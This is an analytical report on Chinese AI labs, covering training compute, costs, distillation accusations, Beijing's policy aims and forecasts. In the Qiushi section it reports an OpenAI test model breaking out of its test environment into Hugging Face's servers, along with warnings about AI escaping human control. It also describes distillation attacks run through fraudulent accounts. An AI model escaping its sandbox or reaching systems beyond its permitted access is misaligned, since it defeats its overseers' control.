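where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts the next token. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations.

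According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. This estimate omits post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, and part of the work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. Post-training adds little to V3's total, because it took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported.

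The reported hours are plausible. DeepSeek spent 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly 17 percent of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which a competent team can achieve. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, using V3's architecture and a rule of thumb for the ideal amount of data instead of DeepSeek's token count. This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, though nobody outside the company can verify how many tokens it used.

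The same formula gives estimates for later models. The inputs come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot's model card for K3.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
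| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 104 billion | Not disclosed | Unknown |

### The $6 million claim

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into the R1 model. When R1 became famous in January 2025, many people took the figure as the cost of building a frontier model from nothing, which DeepSeek had never claimed.

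The $5.6 million figure also excludes the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months, and renting such a cluster for two months might cost that much. Buying a cluster of that size would cost about $63 million at $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the price that Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI's Abilene site.

The cost of the experiments is harder to estimate. Epoch AI has compared total spending on research compute with the cost of final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, using financial disclosures for the two Chinese companies. DeepSeek has published no comparable accounts. If its final run took a third of the research compute, the whole effort would have cost about $17 million in rented chips, and if it took a tenth, about $56 million. Those fractions are only illustrations, but the full cost could be far above the headline figure even before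 salaries.

Later estimates of the final run's cost broadly support DeepSeek's figure. The outside estimate above is just $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper chip-hours. Commentators misused the figure by comparing the cost of this one run with the billions that American companies spend in total.

A fairer comparison is with another model's final training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on somewhat better chips and with similar or worse results. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $62 million. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses, so V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the saving. The gain was real, but other developers could copy the design. "Money has never been the problem for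 us," DeepSeek's chief executive said, blaming the bans on advanced chips instead.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's V4 report has no section on cost. Training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3. At V3's training speed and chip rental price, that would take 7.9 million chip-hours and cost $16 million. The true figures could be well above or below these, since V4 has a new architecture and its training speed can't be inferred from V3's chip-hours.

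V4-Flash shows more clearly how much DeepSeek's methods have improved. It took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3, released sixteen months earlier, but DeepSeek reports that it roughly matches GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests when given a large reasoning budget. Longer post-training explains part of this, and DeepSeek chose the tests. The company is fairly modest about the larger model, which it puts 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning. CAISI estimated that the larger model was eight months behind.

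Some of DeepSeek's savings come after training. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory to store earlier text. This makes long tasks cheaper to run, both for customers and in DeepSeek's own post-training, but it does not reduce the six operations per parameter in the formula.

For K3, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^11 operations per token, but the total can't be calculated because Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026) notes that the company also withheld the number and type of chips and the hours used. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it took 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If it trained on as many as V4-Pro, it took 2.1 × 10^25. At V3's training speed and chip rental price, those runs would cost $16 million and $33 million, respectively.

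Even the higher figure could be far below what Moonshot spent on the final model, because post-training has grown. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated temporary computers where K3 could install software and run tests. Post-training was 0.2 percent of the reported hours for V3, but nobody outside Moonshot knows the share for K3, so a "$6 million" headline about K3 would be even less well supported than the one about V3.

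### Algorithmic progress and the world trend

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a company reach the same capability with less training compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift in the line that relates training compute to capability.

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was threefold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly later models match an existing model with less compute.

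The rate at which compute needs fall determines how much compute a follower needs to repeat what the leader has done. If they fall by a factor of *a* each year, a company that reaches the same level *t* years later needs *a*^(−*t*) times the original compute, provided it has access to the improved methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share needed 4 months later | Share needed 8 months later |
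|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 69% | 48% |
| 6 times | 55% | 30% |
| 16 times | 40% | 16% |
| 60 times | 26% | 7% |

The highest rates probably exaggerate the advantage of coming second. A reader's comment on the MIRI analysis points out that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their makers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next company to match them was bound to look efficient by comparison.

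The same objection applies to V3. Its elevenfold saving over Llama came within five months, a period in which a sixfold yearly trend would predict only a twofold saving. That puts DeepSeek far ahead of the trend when compared with Llama, but perhaps not ahead at all when compared with the best private methods in the United States.

Moonshot's own figure is closer to the trend. The company says K3, released a year after K2, has about 2.5 times its scaling efficiency, which it explains in its release statement as 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. The gain comes from the architecture, the data and the training recipe, so the older threefold estimate, which concentrates on pre-training, is the better comparison. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.25-fold gain to attention residuals, which let each layer of the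 model draw on the output of much earlier layers. If the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of two.

American companies publish little about their own efficiency, so a recent disclosure from Anthropic is important. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise credits algorithms with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

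Kaplan's numbers weaken the case for a Chinese lead in efficiency. Anyone who compared K3 with an inflated estimate for Claude would have credited Moonshot with an advantage that didn't exist. If the higher assumption about K3's training tokens is right, its pre-training took 2 × 10^25 operations, and some Claude models may have taken no more than that. Kaplan can speak with authority only about Anthropic, but Anthropic is the company Chinese developers most often compare themselves with.

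The available evidence puts Chinese developers roughly on the world trend, though they clearly spend less money. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that they have raised far less capital than their American rivals and suggests lower pay as one possible reason they spend less. Another possible reason, also unrelated to better algorithms, is that they mostly try to catch up, while American companies also pay for the attempts that fail.

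If algorithms matter this much, a shortage of chips for the final training run matters less than it seems. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips for experiments would still be a handicap. One way around this handicap is to learn directly from the leader's models.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one, is a standard technique. Moonshot trained nine specialized teacher models for K3 and then distilled them into one, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and DeepSeek did something similar for V4. The dispute is about companies using a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

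In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
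| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |

The prompts show several ways to use a rival's model. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give DeepSeek's own model worked examples to imitate. Other prompts used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric. Companies can also have a stronger model invent thousands of tasks for their own model to practice on. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

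Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is good evidence that the companies collected the data, although outsiders cannot inspect the logs. It is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend on American models "in significant part". Anthropic could see the requests but not what the companies did with the answers, and the claim supports chip controls that Anthropic has advocated for years. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

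The US government made its own accusation in July 2026, within a week of K3's launch, when Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, in *White House*). Researchers replied that there was no public evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

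Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, which limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. MiniMax's switch shows that a company can start collecting data within a day, so Fable 5 could have influenced the last stages of K3's post-training, but it almost certainly had little effect on pre-training. Older Claude models could have contributed more, as Anthropic's February report suggests.

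Moonshot's technical report, published a few days after the accusation, describes all nine teachers as in-house models. This does not refute the accusation, because Moonshot could have trained those teachers on Claude's outputs.

### How much distillation helps

Distilled data make up a tiny part of these models' training data. Even if each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 34 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which K2 was trained. A model cannot get its general knowledge from so little text. But post-training uses much less data than pre-training, so adding a few billion tokens of a stronger model's work on hard coding tasks at that stage could make a noticeable difference.

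Lambert thinks distillation from American models made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. He argues that Moonshot solved the same problems of data, architecture and training that OpenAI and Anthropic have to solve. This is an informed opinion, because he has met the Kimi team and knows how such models are built, but he also supports open models and has no access to Moonshot's training data.

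The architecture provides firmer evidence, because nobody can copy a model's internal design from its answers. Standard attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. K3 replaces it in three out of four layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. For each token, it checks what the summary already holds, corrects any error and lets old details fade at different speeds. Chen and colleagues trace the method's development through several years of academic work to Moonshot's own Kimi Linear model.

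DeepSeek's report also describes problems that a lab only copying others would be unlikely to encounter. An earlier technique for passing information between layers often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. To fix this, its engineers restricted the mixing matrix at each layer to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, which stops signals from growing across layers.

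Chinese developers borrow openly too, often from one another. K3's remaining standard attention layers use a design by DeepSeek. K3's method for halving the data sent to each expert comes from Nvidia, according to Tencent Technology. Without this method, doubling the active experts from 8 to 16 would have doubled the total data sent to experts in each layer.

Pre-training at Moonshot and DeepSeek therefore looks largely independent of American models, while their post-training may depend on them to some extent. Consistent with this, K3 is strongest in coding and agent work, where Anthropic says Moonshot collected data, and weaker in advanced mathematics. But the same pattern would arise if Moonshot had concentrated on what customers pay for. Dependence is more plausible for MiniMax, which had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot.

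A company can also learn from a rival without using the rival's outputs. Knowing that an expensive approach works saves it many failed experiments. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

### Imitation, invention and forecasts

A simple model shows why the source of a follower's progress matters. Let *G* be the leader's advantage in points on some capability scale, and *g* the number of points the leader gains each year. Suppose the follower would gain *r* points a year alone and another *kG* by learning from the leader, since a more distant leader has more to teach. The advantage then changes at the rate

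d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *r* − *kG*.

The gap settles at (*g* − *r*)/*k*. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the recent pace on the ECI, and stays 8 points ahead. The follower could be a pure imitator (*r* = 0), one that would gain 7 points a year alone, or one that gains all 14 alone. All three can produce the same past scores, but they behave differently once conditions change.

| Follower | 6 months after the leader stops | 12 months after the leader stops | 12 months after learning from the leader becomes half as effective |
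|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitator | 3.3 points behind | 1.4 points behind | 12.7 points behind |
| Half its progress its own | 2.3 points behind | 1.3 points ahead | 10.8 points behind |
| Independent | 1 point behind | 6 points ahead | 8 points behind |

The first two columns assume that the leader pauses, and the third assumes that it keeps going. If the leader pauses, an imitator slows as it runs out of things to copy and never overtakes, while an independent follower catches up in about seven months and then pulls ahead. A government that thinks its rival is an imitator would therefore expect to lose most of its lead by pausing but stay in first place. If the rival is actually an independent follower, it will be well ahead within a year.

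The model leaves out a lot, including chips and the possibility that the leader learns from the follower's papers. Its parameters are also guesses, and they probably differ between MiniMax and DeepSeek. But the last column suggests a test, because American companies have begun to make distillation harder. If they succeed, the Chinese developers that depend most on distillation should fall further behind over the next year, while independent ones keep pace. The November chip rule will complicate the comparison, because it could slow a company such as Moonshot whether or not it can still train on Claude's answers.

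## Official documents and company statements about China's aims

If American AI developers slowed down, how Chinese developers responded would depend on what they and their government want and on what they can build. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people in the industry, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. The last step is a claim about China's aims, and many who make it admit to Thompson that they are not China experts.

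People disagree about whether China aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Public evidence suggests that China's central government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, while the founders of several leading companies want to build AGI. Wanting to build AGI does not necessarily mean being determined to build it first.

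### How analysts read Chinese sources

Analysts first ask who issued a statement, because officials have to act on some texts and can ignore others. A call from the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top leaders, sets the direction for everyone. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans that ministries and provinces turn into their own programs. The legislature adopts the five-year plan, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes as a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the plan's priorities. A party journal shows which ideas the leadership is willing to see in print, but its editors can't allocate chips or money. A signed commentary on the journal's website carries even less weight.

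Party newspapers often explain afterwards what a high-level statement meant. In spring 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能, which many foreign readers translated as AGI. The *People's Daily* explained the term a couple of months later, in an article cited in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The article contrasted AI built for one task with AI that can handle many. It described the second kind as still in its early stages and did not require it to be smarter than people.

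The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and much of the disagreement about Beijing's aims is over how to read it. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats the State Council's 2017 plan as an announcement that China intended to build AGI. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, from the consultancy Trivium China, identifies the current five-year plan, released nine years later, as the first major national policy document to mention AGI explicitly.

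Translators can also make a document sound more enthusiastic than its drafters did. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, translates a phrase in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese sentence uses only the verb "explore" (探索), with no "actively".

Budgets are usually a better guide to China's aims than the wording of official documents. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the government spent only about $300 million on the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan, and the money went to dozens of small research projects. The industry ministry later named AGI as a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, but the projects it described were data centers with just 1,024 chips, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

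### What the documents commit anyone to

| Document | Issuer | On general AI | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | Wording in dispute | World's primary AI innovation center by 2030; targets for industry output |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | State Council | No target | Adoption of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
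| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | "Explore" paths toward it | Carry out AI Plus; study whether to build very large computing clusters |
| Announcement on AI law, 3 November 2026 | State planning agency | None | Speed up legislation; no date |
| *Qiushi* essay, 16 November 2026 | Party's theory journal | Warns that AI could escape control | None |

The 2017 plan is the usual source for the claim that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its targets are mostly economic. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* lists them as a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and over 1 trillion in 2030, and China could reach all three by selling facial recognition and factory software. But the plan also contains a principle that would suit a national AGI project, which Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *China AI Strategy* summarizes as using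 the socialist system to concentrate resources on major AI projects. The small grants that followed suggest officials did not apply this principle to AGI.

AI Plus sets firmer targets, which are for the use of AI. A province can meet them with models months behind the best American ones, provided that local companies and offices adopt those models. Analysts who see a race interpret the policy differently. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing treats AGI and adoption as mutually reinforcing, and that AI Plus tied frontier models to industrial upgrading with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Factories would benefit from better models, but an official who is judged on adoption has no particular reason to pay for the world's best one.

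The five-year plan outranks the other texts in the table, but its reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Trivium China reads "explore" as a hedge, suggesting that Beijing may doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that many of the plan's AI passages repeat AI Plus almost word for word.

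The passages on compute are more relevant to the question of a race. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will conduct feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" and strengthen the nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power. A government that wanted to merge the country's compute would need both. But a feasibility study doesn't commit the government to building the clusters, and the stated purposes include matching supply with demand and cutting costs for small and medium-sized companies, which would spread compute out. The plan also provides for more university places at favored institutions, new courses in AI and chips, and an immigration system for high-technology talent. All of this would help an AGI project, along with nearly every other use of AI.

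Press reports gave more attention to another phrase, "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents these measures as support for China's bid to lead the world in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Trivium China places the phrase in the plan's section on technological self-reliance. The difference matters because a country under export controls has good reason to want its own chips whether or not it believes in AGI.

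Of the state documents, the November announcement on AI legislation commits the government to the least. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle. He gave no date and published no draft, and China still has no national AI law. The justice minister had promised in March to speed up research on such legislation. The announcement is evidence that officials want control over AI, but it does not cover how fast companies may develop it.

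### The *Qiushi* essay on AI escaping human control

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Communist Party's main theory journal. In its 16 November 2026 issue, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

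jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The post also records two reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 in the looser sense of a "burst" of intelligence rather than runaway self-improvement, and some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

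The looser translation weakens the passage only somewhat, because the warning about human survival is explicit either way. The warning's place in the essay is more revealing. It comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The remedies that follow, mostly for those more familiar problems, are better tools for detecting risks, shared standards, and cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control, but also wants governments to leave industry room to experiment. The essay doesn't call for anyone to slow down, and it blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and for damaging trust.

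The warning has nevertheless moved into more authoritative Party publications. In July, an OpenAI test model broke out of its test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. On *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) cited the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* to argue that loss of control was a growing concern, and partly blamed America's light regulation. Four months later, the journal itself published a stronger warning under a more authoritative heading. The website repeated that warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

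*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that China's state security minister set out six main AI risks in a September essay. The headline indicates that Beijing rejected the US calls at about the same time. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers.

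These warnings make it harder to argue that nobody near the top of the Chinese system takes superintelligence seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer had already made this point in 2025, arguing that people who fear AI will escape control must think such AI is possible. But a government can respond to that fear by slowing down, by seeking an agreement, or by trying to control the technology first. The *Qiushi* essay supports seeking an agreement and does not mention trying to control the technology first.

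### What the companies want

The heads of the leading Chinese developers are much more direct than the planners. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Thompson reports that Liang expressed the same commitment in a closed meeting with investors in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript. The private setting makes the statement more credible, although founders also have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

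Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and described it as AI that can perform more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up about half of the world's economic output. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, he described AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI hardware, which makes his statements more credible, though much of that hardware will serve ordinary cloud customers.

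Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". At a Beijing summit in January 2026, he quoted his company's chatbot as saying that work on AGI should continue because giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates the talks.

Remarks by Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, show why such statements need careful reading. ChinaTalk's Believer quotes him on research into superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". But at the January summit, Tang described superintelligence as something that might exceed human capabilities "in certain areas", which chess programs already do. He also said that the gap with America might still be widening. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that he called brute-force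 scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. By November, jacquesthibs reports, Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which is closer to what American companies mean by recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

Baidu founder Robin Li disagrees. He has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* says that companies often have no shared definition of AGI, so an executive's statement may reflect only a personal view. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, says most people use the term to raise funds. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which fits Tang's January remarks better than Wu's.

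A company can sincerely aim for AGI without trying to get there first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics institute, told Thompson that he thinks Chinese companies believe in AGI and self-improving AI more than most analysts suppose. But he says they see themselves as fast followers, who can let American companies solve the hard problems of safety and then use the results. Other companies may want to race but lack the compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI was putting a huge amount into research on the next generation of models. He was cautious about Chinese companies' chances of taking the lead.

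### Is China racing to AGI?

The argument that China isn't racing to AGI rests on how the government spends its money and attention. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race a powerful but misleading narrative. GMF's *China’s Next Technology Push* argues that the five-year plan puts broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation, and Arcesati's *China’s next five-year bet on AI* likewise highlights self-reliance and diffusion. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they see it as an aid to many industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that most Chinese companies also compete on things other than AGI and talk about it less, though Liang and Wu are exceptions.

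The best evidence for this view is that Beijing has not taken some obvious steps to speed up AI development. ChinaTalk's Skeptic estimated that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across many smaller data centers and often underused. Regulators also made Baidu wait months for permission to release its first chatbot, a requirement that a government in a hurry might have waived. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

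CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concludes that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that DeepSeek shares this goal with other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. In an earlier study, CSET researchers looked for evidence of China's claimed pursuit of AGI in scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but the researchers found a substantial body of work on possible precursors of AGI and concluded that China's claims were genuine. The papers show that Chinese scientists work on AGI, which few people dispute, but not how high AGI ranks among the government's priorities.

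The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that Beijing mobilizes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies together under what officials call the "new national system". If so, the lack of a single AGI project, public or secret, is weak evidence that Beijing isn't pursuing AGI. Founders supply the ambition, universities supply the researchers, and the state supplies cheap capital, land and power. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Several provinces and cities also have their own AGI initiatives.

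The Chinese state is putting considerable money into AI but spreading it widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips and algorithms to robots, drones and new materials. A separate state AI fund has 60 billion yuan. The planned national network of data centers would cost about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $650 billion that, according to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026. This comparison leaves out China's private companies, which also spend a lot, but it suggests that the Chinese government is not yet trying to outspend its rivals to reach AGI.

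Some of the Skeptic's evidence is out of date, because China now has at least one site of roughly the scale the Skeptic said it lacked. Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without people. These developments strengthen the case that Chinese laboratories are racing, or would like to. They are much weaker evidence of the government's aims, since companies are behind most of them.

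Analysts disagree partly because those who deny a race mostly cite government plans and budgets, while those who see one rely heavily on what company founders say. The most plausible reading is that Beijing wants AI adoption and self-reliance, tolerates and partly funds companies that want AGI, and has not decided to make AGI a national goal. That could change quickly, because the companies have already built much of what a national effort would need.

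Outsiders may also be looking for the wrong kind of race. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than suddenly through self-improving software. This expectation also suits China's position, since the country is short of chips and strong in robotics. If Chinese leaders share it, AI Plus, with its emphasis on factories, could be their route to AGI as well as a policy for spreading the use of AI. The problem with this idea is that almost any industrial policy would then count as evidence of a race.

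### Evidence that would settle the question

Much of the news about Chinese AI is consistent with both views, because a government would want better models, more domestic chips and more AI graduates in either case. Telling the views apart requires evidence of actions that a government interested mainly in adoption would have little reason to take.

The clearest signal would be a merger of the leading companies' compute into one national project, as *AI 2027* imagines. Taking chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would hurt the services that AI Plus is meant to spread. In 2025, ChinaTalk described a similar signal as a radical centralization of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. The tone has changed somewhat since then, but mainly toward concern about safety.

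A merger of the country's compute would be strong evidence that Beijing is racing, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that Beijing is racing, and that in a given year a racing government would visibly merge the country's compute with a probability of 30 percent and any other government with a probability of 3 percent. If a merger happened, the analyst's estimate should rise to 77 percent. If the year passed without one, it should fall only to 19 percent, because a racing government might leave the work to competing companies or hide the merger. These inputs are invented, but the result explains why several years without a national project have not ended the argument.

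Smaller signs may come sooner. One is whether officials with influence over who gets Huawei's scarce chips favor frontier laboratories or the hospitals, factories and local governments that AI Plus is supposed to serve. If the promised AI law required companies to obtain approval before large training runs, that would be hard to reconcile with a race, whereas an exemption for a few favored laboratories would point toward one. An order to all leading companies to stop publishing their weights would suggest that Beijing had begun to value a lead more than adoption. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max isn't such a sign, because a company can have commercial reasons to withhold a model.

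The five-year plan's feasibility studies for very large clusters are particularly worth following to see how any resulting site is used. If many companies rent it by the hour, the government will have built more infrastructure for AI Plus. Giving one laboratory most of it for a single training run would go beyond what Beijing has yet committed to in its published plans.

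## Timeline models and scenarios that include China

The best-known forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about American companies, and they include China mainly as the rival that makes those companies afraid to slow down. Chinese progress could also affect when transformative AI arrives in at least four other ways, some of which would delay it.

### How Chinese progress can change the date

Chinese research can speed up AI progress elsewhere. In *America First*, mtslive notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models. The effect on timelines is probably modest. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms. By that estimate, if Chinese papers made American algorithmic progress 10 percent faster, overall progress would be about 5 percent faster, and a milestone three years away would arrive less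 than two months early.

Chinese models can also change a forecast by providing new evidence, even if they don't speed up AI progress. Forecasters often express a milestone as an amount of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a Chinese model shows that a milestone needs only half as much as forecasters had assumed. They should move their date about three and a half months earlier. A saving that only continues the usual trend in algorithms should not change the date, because the forecast already includes that trend.

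Fear of China can raise American spending on AI and make it politically harder to delay AI development. Lawfare provides direct evidence of the political effect. It quotes Vice President Vance's concern that if America paused for safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and reports that politicians and companies often cite the race as a reason for light regulation. The share of spending due to China is harder to estimate because American companies also compete with one another.

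A capable second developer also limits what a pause can achieve. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the pause delays transformative AI only until the follower builds it.

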